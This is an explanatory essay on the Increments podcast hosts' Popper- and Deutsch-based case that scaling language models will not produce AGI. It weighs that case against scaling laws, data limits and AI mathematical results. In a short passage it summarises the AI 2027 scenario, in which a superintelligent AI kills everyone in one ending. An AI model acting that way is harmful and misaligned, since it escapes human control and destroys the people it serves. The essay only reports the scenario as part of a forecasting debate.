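# The Increments podcast's case, drawn from Popper and Deutsch, that scaling language models will not produce AGI

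## The hosts and the ideas they take from Popper and Deutsch

Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani, two friends from Calgary, started *Increments*, a podcast on philosophy and science, in May 2020. In several episodes they argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do any intellectual work a person can, will not come from scaling language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Scaling means making a model bigger and training it on more text with more computation. They also argue that forecasts of an AI catastrophe rest on bad reasoning about the future. Both arguments are based on critical rationalism, a theory of how knowledge grows that the hosts take from the philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) and from David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a founder of the theory of quantum computing.

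### The hosts and their AI episodes

Chugg and Masrani introduce themselves on *Increments* as a PhD student in statistics and a machine-learning researcher who "get into trouble arguing about everything except machine learning and statistics". My Podcast Data listed 104 episodes of the podcast by June 2026, on subjects as different as recycling and Vladimir Nabokov.

Chugg studied mathematics and computer science before his doctorate in statistics and machine learning; *Aaditya Ramdas' Group*, the page of his supervisor's research group, lists him under both. He came to the podcast from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and calculation how to do the most good. He has since turned against part of it, objecting in *What we don't owe the future* that longtermists, who give great weight to people in the distant future, offer nothing concrete.

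Masrani came to these ideas through Popper. He took his PhD at the University of British Columbia in 2023, worked at Huawei's Canadian research arm and now runs an engineering studio, according to his website, *Vaden Masrani*. His doctoral laboratory specialised in Bayesian machine learning, and his thesis dealt with variational inference, a way of approximating Bayesian calculations that are too large to do exactly. The hosts therefore have a working knowledge of the mathematics behind Bayesian epistemology, which they attack. This is the view that people should hold beliefs as probabilities and update them on evidence by Bayes' rule. Masrani is happy to use the mathematics in statistics and engineering but rejects it as an account of what to believe.

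The AI episodes began before ChatGPT existed. Episode 43, on AGI and AI safety, dates from 28 August 2022, according to My Podcast Data's *Explorez tous les épisodes de Increments*. Episode 49, with Rosie Campbell, then on OpenAI's safety team, followed in early 2023. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and fears that AI will end humanity, has debated the hosts twice. Doom Debates released the first debate, *Is P(Doom) Meaningful*, on 8 November 2024, and it became episode 76 of Increments. Chugg and Masrani say in *Is P(doom) Meaningful* that they got only about halfway through the first subject. The second debate, episode 77, followed on 19 November. In episode 90, of 18 August 2025, the hosts answered a video on superintelligence by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. On 28 April 2026 they recorded a conversation with the writer Robert Wright, who also released it on his own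 podcast as *AI, Evolution, and The God Test* (2026).

### Popper: guess, then look for the mistake

David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that logic does not justify generalising from experience, which is how most people would say science works. The sun has risen every day on record, but it does not follow that it will rise tomorrow, because the next case may always differ. Replying that generalising has worked well so far does not help, because that is another generalisation from experience. Popper added that any finite set of observations fits infinitely many theories, so the data alone cannot single one out.

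In "Creative Blocks", a 2012 essay for *Aeon*, Deutsch writes that for thousands of consecutive days the calendars he saw showed a year beginning with 19. When the year began with 20 one morning, he was not surprised, because he based his expectation on his knowledge of how calendars work rather than on what he had seen before.

Popper answered Hume by giving up induction. On his account, people start from a problem, guess at a solution and then look for errors in it. This process can expose errors, but it never makes a theory certain. Suppose a theory T implies an observation O. Seeing O does not prove T, because a rival theory may also imply O. If O fails to appear, then either T or another of the experimenter's assumptions is false.

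The neurophysiologist John Eccles's work on the synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, is a clear example, and the hosts included his recollection of it in the notes to episode 81, which My Podcast Data reproduces. Eccles guessed that an electric current carried signals across the synapse, while Henry Dale and Otto Loewi held that one cell releases a chemical that acts on the next. In the 1940s Popper, then teaching in New Zealand, persuaded Eccles to state the electrical hypothesis so exactly that an experiment could refute it. It now implied that when one cell inhibited, or quietened, another, the voltage inside the receiving cell would shift in a particular direction. In 1951 Eccles and his colleagues began to record from inside motor neurones, the cells that drive muscles, and found that the voltage shifted the opposite way. Eccles had held the idea for nearly two decades, but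 he wrote that thanks to Popper he could "accept joyfully this death of the brain-child", and he began working on the chemical theory instead.

A vaguer hypothesis would have survived that experiment, and Popper thought this a mark against vagueness. He preferred theories that claim a lot. Chugg and Masrani quote his weather example in the notes to episode 93. Let *a* be "it will rain on Friday" and *b* "it will be fine on Saturday", and write Ct for a statement's content, roughly how much it tells us, and p for its probability. Then the combined statement *ab* obeys two rules that run in opposite directions:

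Ct(a) ≤ Ct(ab) ≥ Ct(b)

p(a) ≥ p(ab) ≤ p(b)

If rain on Friday and sun on Saturday each have a one in two chance and are independent, the chance of both is one in four. Someone who cared only about high probability would therefore do best to say almost nothing. Popper concluded that scientists, who seek theories with more and more content, cannot also be aiming for high probability. Bayesians reasonably reply that a bold theory can start out improbable and become probable as evidence comes in, and that wanting informative theories is compatible with wanting likely ones. The hosts' refusal to put a number on the chance of an AI catastrophe stems partly from this old dispute.

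Popper may not have got rid of induction. The hosts invited the philosopher Tamler Sommers to argue the point in episode 75, and their reading list included a paper by Wesley Salmon. Salmon's best-known objection is that if a theory's past success under testing gives no reason to trust it in future, an engineer building a bridge has no reason to choose a well-tested theory over an untried one. Popper answered that nothing is more rational to act on than the theory that has best withstood criticism. That is sensible advice, but it looks a lot like unacknowledged induction. The objection matters for AI because the hosts criticize deep learning for relying on induction, and that criticism is weaker if people cannot do without something similar.

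### Deutsch: explanations that are hard to vary

A guess can be testable without being worth testing. Deutsch's example, from an earlier book, is the theory that eating a kilogram of grass cures the common cold. Anyone could test it, but nobody bothers because it doesn't explain how grass would cure a cold. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he proposed that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that each detail helps explain the phenomenon, so changing any of them ruins the explanation.

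Deutsch applies this standard to the Greek myth of the seasons. Hades, god of the underworld, abducts Persephone and releases her on condition that she return every year. While she is away, her mother Demeter, goddess of the harvest, grieves and makes the earth cold and barren. The myth accounts for winter, but a version without the grief would fit the same facts. Deutsch suggests that Persephone might instead have escaped and come back each spring to take revenge by cooling the underworld, which drives its heat up to the surface and gives us summer. And if the Greeks had learned that their winter is summer in Australia, they could easily have changed the story so that Demeter chilled only the lands near her.

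The modern explanation of the seasons is that the Earth's axis tilts relative to the plane of its orbit and keeps pointing in nearly the same direction all year. The northern hemisphere leans towards the Sun and gets more direct sunlight for half the year, and the southern hemisphere does for the other half. Opposite seasons in the two hemispheres follow from this without a separate assumption. An astronomer who found that Australia had its winter in January could not save the theory by adjusting the tilt, because every tilt gives opposite seasons.

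Deutsch offers no measure of how hard to vary an explanation is, so critics have to judge this for themselves. Many of his opponents among the rationalists, the online community around the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, prefer a formally defined standard that favours the hypothesis the shortest computer program can express, other things being equal. The two standards often favour the same theory, but the two sides disagree about what a theory is for. A short program that correctly predicts the seasons would satisfy the formal standard, while Deutsch would still want to know why the seasons occur.

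### Universal explainers

Deutsch uses "creativity" narrowly, to mean the ability to produce new explanatory knowledge. He holds that anyone who has this ability can in principle understand whatever can be explained, and he calls people "universal explainers." They may lack the time or memory for a particular problem, but they can add to both with paper, computers and help from other people.

Deutsch thinks universality of this kind is all or nothing, and he supports the claim with cases where a small change in a system removed every limit at once. Roman numerals eventually need new symbols for larger numbers, whereas ten digits and a rule about their position can express any whole number. Computers made a similar jump. A machine built for one sort of calculation can do only that sort, but a general-purpose computer can carry out any computation, given the right program and enough time and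 memory. Deutsch thinks our ancestors made a jump like this when they became able to explain things, and that no other animal has come part of the way.

The analogy is suggestive but not conclusive. A laptop is a universal computer but explains nothing, so universal explanation has to be a property of some program that runs on the hardware. Nobody has written that program or proved that it has no weaker versions. If explanatory creativity comes in degrees, successive models might gradually approach it. But if Deutsch is right that it doesn't, a model can get better at everything else for years without getting any closer to being a person.

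### Why Deutsch thinks AGI is possible, and what he thinks is missing

Deutsch nevertheless thinks AGI must be possible, and "Creative Blocks" opens with an argument for this. A brain is a physical object. A universal computer with enough time and memory can simulate whatever any physical object does, as finely as one likes, a principle Deutsch put in its modern form in a 1985 paper. Brains create explanations, so some program would create them too. Anyone who rejects the argument has to deny its second step, as the physicist Roger Penrose does by proposing that the brain uses physics that no computer can reproduce. The hosts discussed Penrose's "proof" (the quotation marks are theirs) with the podcaster Bruce Nielson in episode 60.

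The hosts' confidence that machines could think comes more from Deutsch than from Popper. In an essay they discussed in episode 42, Popper wrote that we do not argue with a thermometer. He also wrote that a machine that came to behave like a man might fool us into believing that it argues, until we analysed its mechanism.

Deutsch's second, discouraging conclusion is that the field first needs a philosophical advance, a theory of how creativity works. He expects that no amount of computing power can replace it. Programmers can write a converter from Celsius to Fahrenheit because they can specify beforehand what it should output for each input. His other example is a program that must produce a new explanation of dark matter, good enough for a physics journal. Nobody can specify that output in advance without already having the explanation.

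The first conclusion is much better supported than the second. Knowing that a suitable program exists doesn't tell us how to find it, and there is a precedent for finding one without a theory of creativity, because evolution produced human beings that way. Deutsch replies in *The Beginning of Infinity* that nobody understands how evolution creates knowledge well enough to reproduce it in a computer, and that programs said to evolve solutions had mostly drawn on their programmers' ingenuity. He was writing in 2011 about software whose workings people largely designed, whereas the workings of language models develop largely through training.

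### How a language model is trained

Engineers begin with a very large body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of learning from text, a procedure compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows and computes a penalty, the loss:

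loss = −log p(actual next token)

With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and about 2.3 if it gave it one tenth. The procedure then slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The model learns whatever it does about grammar or chemistry because this lowers the loss, not because a programmer told it.

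A pretrained model continues text, and it will continue a foolish argument as readily as a sound one. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the kinds that earn a reward more likely. Sometimes the reward comes from a second model that has learned which answers people prefer. For mathematics and programming, it can come from checking whether the final number matches the known solution or the code passes its tests. The model may attempt one problem dozens of times and mostly fail, and training strengthens whatever led to the successes. The developers specify how to recognise a good answer and leave the model to find one. Somebody must still supply the check, but this is a looser demand than the one Deutsch thought impossible to meet for dark matter.

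## Can a system trained to predict text learn to create explanations?

Chugg and Masrani do not expect this kind of training to produce AGI, however far developers push it. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AGI requires explanatory creativity, in Deutsch's sense.
2. This ability is distinct from finding patterns, so a system does not acquire it by becoming extremely good at finding them.
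3. Training on prediction rewards a model for fitting the patterns in its data.
4. More of the same training will therefore not produce AGI.

The first two premises come from Deutsch. Richard Meadows, an essayist and a friend of the hosts, adopts both in *Why I am No Longer an AI Doomer* (2025), a post on his blog, Deep Dish. He calls creativity a step-change rather than a spectrum, and he thinks AI has no prospect of acquiring it by current methods. The hosts mainly contribute the conclusion and the complaint that deep learning relies on induction, which supports the third premise.

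Some critical rationalists go further on the second premise. *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence*, an essay posted to the rationalist forum LessWrong by someone other than the hosts, divides everything into universal knowledge creators and things that create no knowledge, and it puts dogs in the second group. On this account, evolution wrote the algorithms in a dog's brain, and the dog's experience only tunes their parameters. Training a language model also tunes parameters, but it builds most of the model's algorithms too, instead of starting with ones a programmer wrote. Evolution did that building for dogs, and it also did it for humans, where it led to creativity.

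So the conclusion also depends on assuming that training can only produce the abilities it directly rewards. Meadows, who first dismissed ChatGPT as a souped-up autocomplete but later decided he was wrong, gives a reason to doubt this. He says that to keep getting better at prediction, language models had to work out causes and build models of the world, and that they arrived at rules that solved problems not in their training data. He thinks denying that they understand things distorts the meaning of "understand".

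A defender of the argument could answer that understanding an old explanation is much easier than creating a new one, but Deutsch can't easily say this. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he argues that nobody can copy an explanation straight out of someone else's words. The listener has to guess at the meaning and correct the guess, which takes the same creativity that produced the explanation. Deutsch would presumably deny that language models understand anything, but anyone who grants Meadows's point and keeps the rest of Deutsch's theory has to explain why a model that can understand explanations couldn't also create them.

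### The universal approximation theorem

A mathematical argument seems to bypass all of this. A brain turns inputs into outputs, so it computes a function. Neural networks can approximate any function, so some neural network can do what a brain does, including being creative.

The theorem behind this argument dates from around 1989. Take a continuous function f that assigns a number to every list x of n input numbers, where each input stays within a fixed range. Pick an error ε greater than zero, as small as you like. Then there is a network with one layer of N hidden units,

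g(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N),

such that |f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every allowed x. Here σ is a fixed S-shaped curve, and the a's, w's and b's are the parameters. With a single input it is easy to see why this works. Subtracting one steep S-curve from another that rises slightly earlier leaves a narrow bump, and enough bumps of the right heights will trace out any continuous curve.

Chugg answered the argument when Meadows came on *Increments* to discuss his essay, and Meadows included the answer in a follow-up post, *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*. Chugg accepts the theorem but objects that the network may have to be exponentially large. Suppose we cut the range of each input into ten and give every cell its own bump. One input needs ten bumps, two inputs need a hundred, and a hundred inputs need 10¹⁰⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He also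 objects that the theorem only guarantees that a suitable network exists. To learn anything about the networks people build, he says, you have to look at the patterns in the training data, the optimiser, the architecture and the size.

The point about size is the weaker of the two, because it describes the worst case, and functions with some structure can need far fewer units. Language models already handle inputs thousands of tokens long, so the functions involved in writing English can't be anywhere near the worst case. We don't know whether the same is true of explaining things, but human brains do it with about 86 billion neurons.

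Chugg's point about existence seems right. Training starts from random parameters and adjusts them step by step towards a lower loss or a higher reward, and the theorem doesn't imply that this process will reach a network that can explain dark matter. His objection therefore defeats a proof that neural networks must succeed, but it doesn't show that they will fail. He also advises people to look at the details, which are different for every model, and that advice counts against anyone who is sure from first principles that neural networks will fail.

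### Could reinforcement learning select for creativity?

Several readers of Meadows's essay thought he had underrated reinforcement learning. On r/slatestarcodex, a Reddit forum for readers of the blogger Scott Alexander, the user thomas_mk argued that evolution selected for creativity because it was useful in general, not so that Einstein could discover relativity, and that enough reinforcement learning on hard problems could select for it too. Another user, mirrortruth, added that laboratories had started with mathematics and programming because answers there are easy to check, and would move on to other subjects.

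Meadows replies with the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. It improved by playing an enormous number of games against itself, each with a clear result. Almost nothing in real life is like this, he says, so he expects reinforcement learning to produce brilliant specialised tools rather than a general intelligence. The appeal to reinforcement learning still "sounds more like a magical invocation" to him than an argument that AGI is near.

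He is right that the comparison with evolution gives no timetable. Evolution took billions of years and had a whole planet, but its feedback was much poorer than AlphaZero's. The only score for an animal's whole life is how many descendants it leaves. If that process produced creativity, then creativity can't require frequent, clear-cut rewards, although producing it within a company's budget may well require them.

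On Substack, Ali Afroz made a different objection. He argued that if a model acts like a superintelligent agent, it hardly matters whether it has goals of its own, and that a method that can imitate a very clever person might eventually imitate someone cleverer. Meadows answers that lots of things are not fundamentally impossible, including a smashed coffee cup reassembling itself on his desk. That is a fair reply to a bare claim of possibility, but Afroz's objection is hard to dismiss in the case of explanations. An actor can imitate a surgeon without being able to operate, but a program that imitated a physicist well enough to produce a correct new explanation of dark matter would have produced the explanation. It is still unclear whether imitation can get that far when most of the text a model learns from is finished work that leaves out the failed guesses.

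Another reader, Disagreeable Me, thinks creativity is just noise followed by selection, and that language models could do both. The noise would come from a setting called temperature. A model gives each possible next token a score z and picks a token with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the model picks the first 98% of the time at T = 0.5, 88% at T = 1 and 73% at T = 2. Disagreeable Me suggests generating many ideas at a high temperature, having the model review them at a low one, and repeating the process with variations on the best.

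This is very close to Popper's conjecture and criticism, and Meadows doesn't reject it outright. He thinks it works for problems whose answers are easy to verify, but that for other problems a person has to supply the taste. He doubts that language models commenting on each other's drafts will bring their writing closer to Virginia Woolf's. He also concedes more than Deutsch's other followers usually do. He finds it "increasingly absurd and embarrassing" to say that AI is not creative in the ordinary sense, and wishes Deutsch had picked another word. But he still maintains that a program can write convincing Bach only because Bach himself wrote so much music first.

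### How would anyone test for it?

The hosts have been asking this since before ChatGPT. Chugg and Masrani (2022) list several questions for episode 43, including whether we can know if current AI systems are being creative. The episode notes include some reading, such as Gary Marcus on the Turing test, but no test of the hosts' own. The hosts discussed testing a machine for creativity again in episode 49, with Rosie Campbell.

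In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Deutsch doesn't think it is a test at all, and Tanett (2023) discussed this with him on her podcast, in *AGI (with David Deutsch)*. He argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* that good replies aren't enough, and that the judge also needs to know where the knowledge in them came from, because a programmer may have put it there. With a language model, the knowledge may instead have come from the people who wrote its training data.

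The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whose work was also on the hosts' reading list, makes a more general argument in Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why*. She says that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition, and that these systems work by mechanisms unlike ours. If she is right, we may not learn much about a machine from whether it passes or fails a test that works well on people.

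Meadows comes closest to a usable test. He says that if Deutsch is right, an AI trained only on material up to the sixteenth century could never have come up with major-minor tonality or the complexity of the fugue. He adds that this is what we see, but that claim is premature because he doesn't mention anyone having trained such a model. Cutting off the training data at a certain date is still a good idea, because it removes the suspicion that the answer was already in the data.

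He also mentions the "Dwarkesh question", named after the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, of why models trained on so much knowledge had not combined any of it into a discovery. In 2025 this was an awkward question for anyone who expected a lot from language models.

### The unit-distance problem

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the conjecture stood out among the thousands of problems he posed because it was easy to state and mathematically deep.

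The problem is to place n points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. The maximum is seven pairs for five points and eighteen for nine. For large n, an obvious approach is a square grid. If neighbouring points are one unit apart, each interior point has four others one unit away. Erdős noticed that a finer grid does better. If neighbours are 1/√5 apart, a point two steps across and one step up is at a distance of √(2² + 1²)/√5, which is 1. Each interior point far enough from the edge then has eight others one unit away, instead of four.

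Still finer grids give each point more partners, and the total number of pairs then grows like

n^(1 + C/log log n),

where C is a positive constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős thought that no arrangement could do substantially better. Physics World reports that the model found one that does, using ideas from algebraic number theory, which is a long way from the simple geometry of the question. In the new arrangements the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount ε. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then improved the bound to ε > 0.014, as MAA's *AI Solves an 80 Year Old Erdos Problem* explains. This is a small gain (n^0.014 doesn't reach 2 until n is about 3 × 10²¹), but the conjecture was about what happens as n grows without limit, and it is false.

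Mathematicians disagreed about how original this was. Arul Shankar, a number theorist at Toronto, said it showed AI models having original, ingenious ideas and carrying them through. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks the Erdős problems, was surprised but would have been more impressed by a proof of the conjecture than a counterexample. Aschieri's *Mechanical Intelligence and Creative Intelligence* quotes him describing the construction as a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalisation of Erdős's own. The MAA's article likewise credits the model with using known ideas and being willing to suppose that Erdős was wrong and keep going until something worked. It adds that a graduate student who had done this would now be a celebrity.

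That last remark is a problem for the hosts because most human mathematics also combines known ideas in new ways, and nobody concludes from this that mathematicians lack creativity. The result also directly answers the Dwarkesh question, since the model connected two parts of mathematics that people had failed to connect in this way for 80 years. Besides showing that the conjecture is false, the construction shows how to improve on Erdős's grid and why the method works, which is at least part of what Deutsch asks of an explanation.

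When the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers wrote about the result on social media, Deutsch replied "Amazing". In *Anthropic's New Hire Should WORRY You, AI is a Math Genius*, Shapira complains that he tagged Deutsch to ask whether the result was new knowledge and got no answer. Shapira had earlier debated Brett Hall, a follower of Deutsch, who maintained that AIs don't create new knowledge. One of Shapira's viewers commented that "amazing" could mean anything from encouragement to sarcasm. The reply doesn't show that Deutsch has changed his mind, since a person can be amazed by what a machine does and still think it isn't explaining anything.

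### Explanation, or search with a checker?

More results had followed by August, when Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, listed two results in cryptanalysis from Anthropic, ten new mathematical results from OpenAI and an attempt by Anthropic's model Claude at the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. Schneier still thought AI models were nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians. Bloom's reservation about counterexamples is now somewhat weaker, because Aschieri, in *What Is Creativity?*, reports that AI has settled three famous conjectures, one of them by proof.

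The hosts' best response is probably that mathematics is the most favourable case for a machine. A proof is either valid or not, so a developer can reward valid ones, and a model can try thousands of approaches and keep those that pass the check. On this view, the successes come from searching where results can be checked, and they are little evidence of what AI can do in subjects where they can't. Terence Tao and OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, took a similar view of AI's strengths in a conversation published by OpenAI (2026) in March, before the Erdős result. They said that AI helps most where verification is strong, while frontier research still depends on human judgement and creativity.

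But "search" alone can't explain how a system finds long proofs. If there are ten plausible moves at each step of a hundred-step proof, there are 10¹⁰⁰ routes to try, far more than any computer could get through. The checker only rejects bad proofs, so something else has to suggest good ones often enough for the checking to be useful. In Popper's terms, suggesting them is the conjecture half of conjecture and criticism. A critical rationalist who calls the process mere search needs to explain how a human mathematician's guesses are different.

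The hosts' case is stronger in science outside mathematics. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Terence Tao* (2026) discusses how Kepler discovered the laws of planetary motion and points out that verifying a correct idea can take decades or longer. In the meantime, the better theory may make worse predictions. Copernicus put the Sun at the center but kept circular motions, and his system wasn't clearly more accurate than the older Earth-centered one. Someone who rewarded astronomers only for predicting where Mars would appear would have had little reason to back him. The third premise is strongest in cases like this, where rewarding prediction can mean discarding a good explanation before it has matured.

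Even so, the argument doesn't quite carry over to language models. In pretraining they learn to predict what people write, which includes people's reasons for preferring Copernicus's theory as well as the positions of Mars. A model might learn from those reasons what made the theory attractive before the data favoured it. It is much harder to say whether the model could judge a new theory in the same way before anyone had argued for it. The mathematical results don't help answer this, because a valid proof can be accepted without waiting for data.

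The Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt has revised his assessment of AI as the evidence has changed. Before the Erdős result, in Epoch AI's interview *Daniel Litt*, he said that models had not really succeeded with problems that require creativity. In May he called the disproof the first autonomous AI result that he found interesting in itself, according to QOSHE's *An AI solution to an 80-year-old problem has shocked mathematicians* (2026). By September, in Li and Litt (2026), an interview also titled *Daniel Litt*, he described the remaining weaknesses as intuition, building theories and identifying the right questions. These abilities are closer to what Deutsch means by creativity than solving a problem someone else has posed, but lacking them is a narrower complaint than Litt's earlier one.

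### What would count against the hosts

A convincing counterexample would have to be an explanation, not only a correct answer. Suppose a language model trained on nothing written after a certain date identified a problem for itself and produced a hard-to-vary explanation that people found only later. Suppose also that nobody had picked this explanation out of a thousand bad ones. It would then be difficult to maintain that prediction and reinforcement learning can't lead to explanatory creativity. A weaker but still serious counterexample would be a mathematical concept that the model came up with itself and that mathematicians adopted because it made sense of results they already had.

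In the parts of their conversation that Meadows transcribed, neither host names a result that would change his mind. In Chugg and Masrani's first debate with Shapira, in 2024, Masrani said he was open to persuasion, but he was asking to hear the full argument for AI catastrophe rather than saying what a machine would have to do to change his mind.

The all-or-nothing view of creativity makes it easy for the hosts to put off saying what result would refute their case. If there are no partial explainers, an impressive result that falls short of full generality is no evidence of creativity, and they can always credit an original-looking idea to something in the training data. Popper made Eccles say in advance which way the voltage at the synapse should move. A fair equivalent for the hosts would be to test a model trained only on text from before a date they choose.

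## Do trends, data limits and probabilities tell us when AGI will come?

Chugg and Masrani also attack forecasts of AGI on grounds that have little to do with creativity. In episode 90, *Disbelieving AI 2027*, from August 2025, they react to an 80,000 Hours video based on the scenario *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had published the scenario with four colleagues that April. In it, a fictional company trains a series of AIs, each of which speeds up work on the next. Around the end of 2027, the company reaches superintelligence, an AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. In one of the two endings, the AI kills everyone. The topics the hosts list for the episode include arguments by authority, the pitfalls of reasoning from trends, and the difference between model size and data.

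### Trends and authorities

The trend forecasters quoted most in 2025 came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then worked out how long a task each model could complete with a 50% success rate. That length had doubled every seven months since 2019. METR predicted that within five years AI could automate "many software tasks that currently take humans a month" (quoted in Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026). The best model of early 2025 managed tasks of about an hour, and a working month is about 167 hours, so reaching month-long tasks would take 7.4 doublings, or a little over four years at that rate.

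In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper warned against mistaking a trend for a law. A trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it, so one that has held for centuries can change within a decade. This is a good reason to ask what keeps METR's curve going. Popper also argued that nobody can predict how knowledge will grow, because anyone who could predict a discovery in detail would already have made it. This argument proves less than it seems to, since people who don't know how to solve a problem can often predict that someone will. Chip makers did this for decades when they forecast how many transistors they would fit on a chip.

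On Deep Dish, Meadows complained that the agents that did so well on METR's chart still struggled to order a burrito and did worse on tasks that more closely resembled messy real life. He also noted that their results on the messy tasks were improving.

It makes sense to trust experts who have often been right about similar questions, as weather forecasters have, but nobody, sceptics included, has that kind of record on AGI. The hosts' reading list for the episode has a paper "pushing back on Doomerism" by Michael I. Jordan, an eminent machine-learning researcher. His arguments may be good, but his eminence is no better evidence about AGI than Kokotajlo's.

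### Can developers run out of text?

The hosts' point about size and data is easiest to see in a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's loss to what went into training it. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of various sizes on various amounts of text, and fitted this formula to the results:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody's next word is entirely predictable. The team's estimates were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. Suppose a developer has one trillion tokens and keeps building bigger models:

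| Parameters | Loss due to size (A/N^a) | Loss due to data (B/D^b) | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.162 | 0.179 | 2.031 |
| 100 billion | 0.074 | 0.179 | 1.943 |
| 1 trillion | 0.034 | 0.179 | 1.903 |
| 10 trillion | 0.015 | 0.179 | 1.885 |

The first tenfold increase in size reduces the loss by 0.088, and the last reduces it by only 0.018. An infinitely large model would still have a loss of 1.869. A model with 100 billion parameters would have a lower loss, 1.858, if it were trained on ten trillion tokens.

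So developers need more text, and the hosts cite an estimate of when it will run out. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues, in the 2024 version of their study, estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They projected how fast training sets would grow and found that the largest would use up this stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. The episode notes give the date as 2027–2028 and call this a coincidence, presumably because *AI 2027* expects superintelligence at about the same time. But the estimate also extrapolates from a trend, so the hosts can't use it with much confidence while rejecting METR's extrapolation.

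Developers could make up the shortage with synthetic data (text written by models). In response, the hosts cite a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles and had it write a replacement for the whole training set. They trained the next model on that text and repeated the process for several generations. The models lost rare material first and eventually wrote nonsense. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval church towers had turned into a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

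The rare material disappears because of sampling. If a fact turns up in one sentence in 10,000 and a model writes 5,000 sentences, there is a 61% chance that none of them contains the fact, in which case the next model has no way to learn it.

The hosts' notes describe the paper as showing that "you can't use synthetic data to train bigger models", which goes well beyond what Shumailov's team tested. The team trained models of the same size on unfiltered output. When it kept just 10% of the original text in each round, the damage was minor.

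Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues answered the paper directly in 2024 by adding each round of synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing it. In a simple statistical model that they could solve exactly, replacing the data n times makes the error n times as large. Adding to it multiplies the error by at most

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²,

which never exceeds 1.65 however many rounds there are. They found the same pattern in small language models. This shows that synthetic data needn't ruin a model, but not that it can stand in for trillions of tokens of new human writing.

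The scaling law also treats all tokens as equally useful. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested this by training small models on every combination of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The data improved partly because people learned to filter it, so developers can get more out of text they already have. Patel and Han think the effect may be smaller in large models, and they did not test synthetic data. They see no particular reason to think synthetic data will be of limited use, but if it is, they expect progress in pretraining to stall.

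### What happened in 2026

The loss of OpenAI's models began falling much faster in 2026. If a shortage of text were holding models back, it should have been falling more slowly by then. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), gives the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's own code, which he had kept out of their training data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR fitted two straight lines to the 13 models' losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If the losses are in natural logarithms, the probability that the models typically gave to the correct next token grew by 2% a year before February 2026 and by 17% a year after.

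The break may be a one-off. *gw's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years before the break, and may then have benefited from two years of research at once. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad indexes of model capability show no matching break.

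The user nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, that the best models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, and that many people thought they saw a second acceleration in late 2025. But OpenAI's models had sped up only once, and so had Anthropic's, about a year later. Examples like these support the hosts' warning about trends, but not the prediction that progress would run out of data.

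Faster progress needn't come from more computation either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the user Tenobrus, who says that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computation more efficiently. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. He still calls loss an excellent research tool, since it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

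The hosts may be right that scaling alone won't produce AGI, but no leading laboratory now relies on scaling alone. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, yet they scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The limits in the scaling law don't apply to this kind of improvement. Chugg also seems to make the broader claim that current research won't produce AGI, since he said in the first debate with Shapira that he didn't think language models and deep learning were the right path. A shortage of text can't establish that broader claim, so it has to rest on the argument about explanatory creativity.

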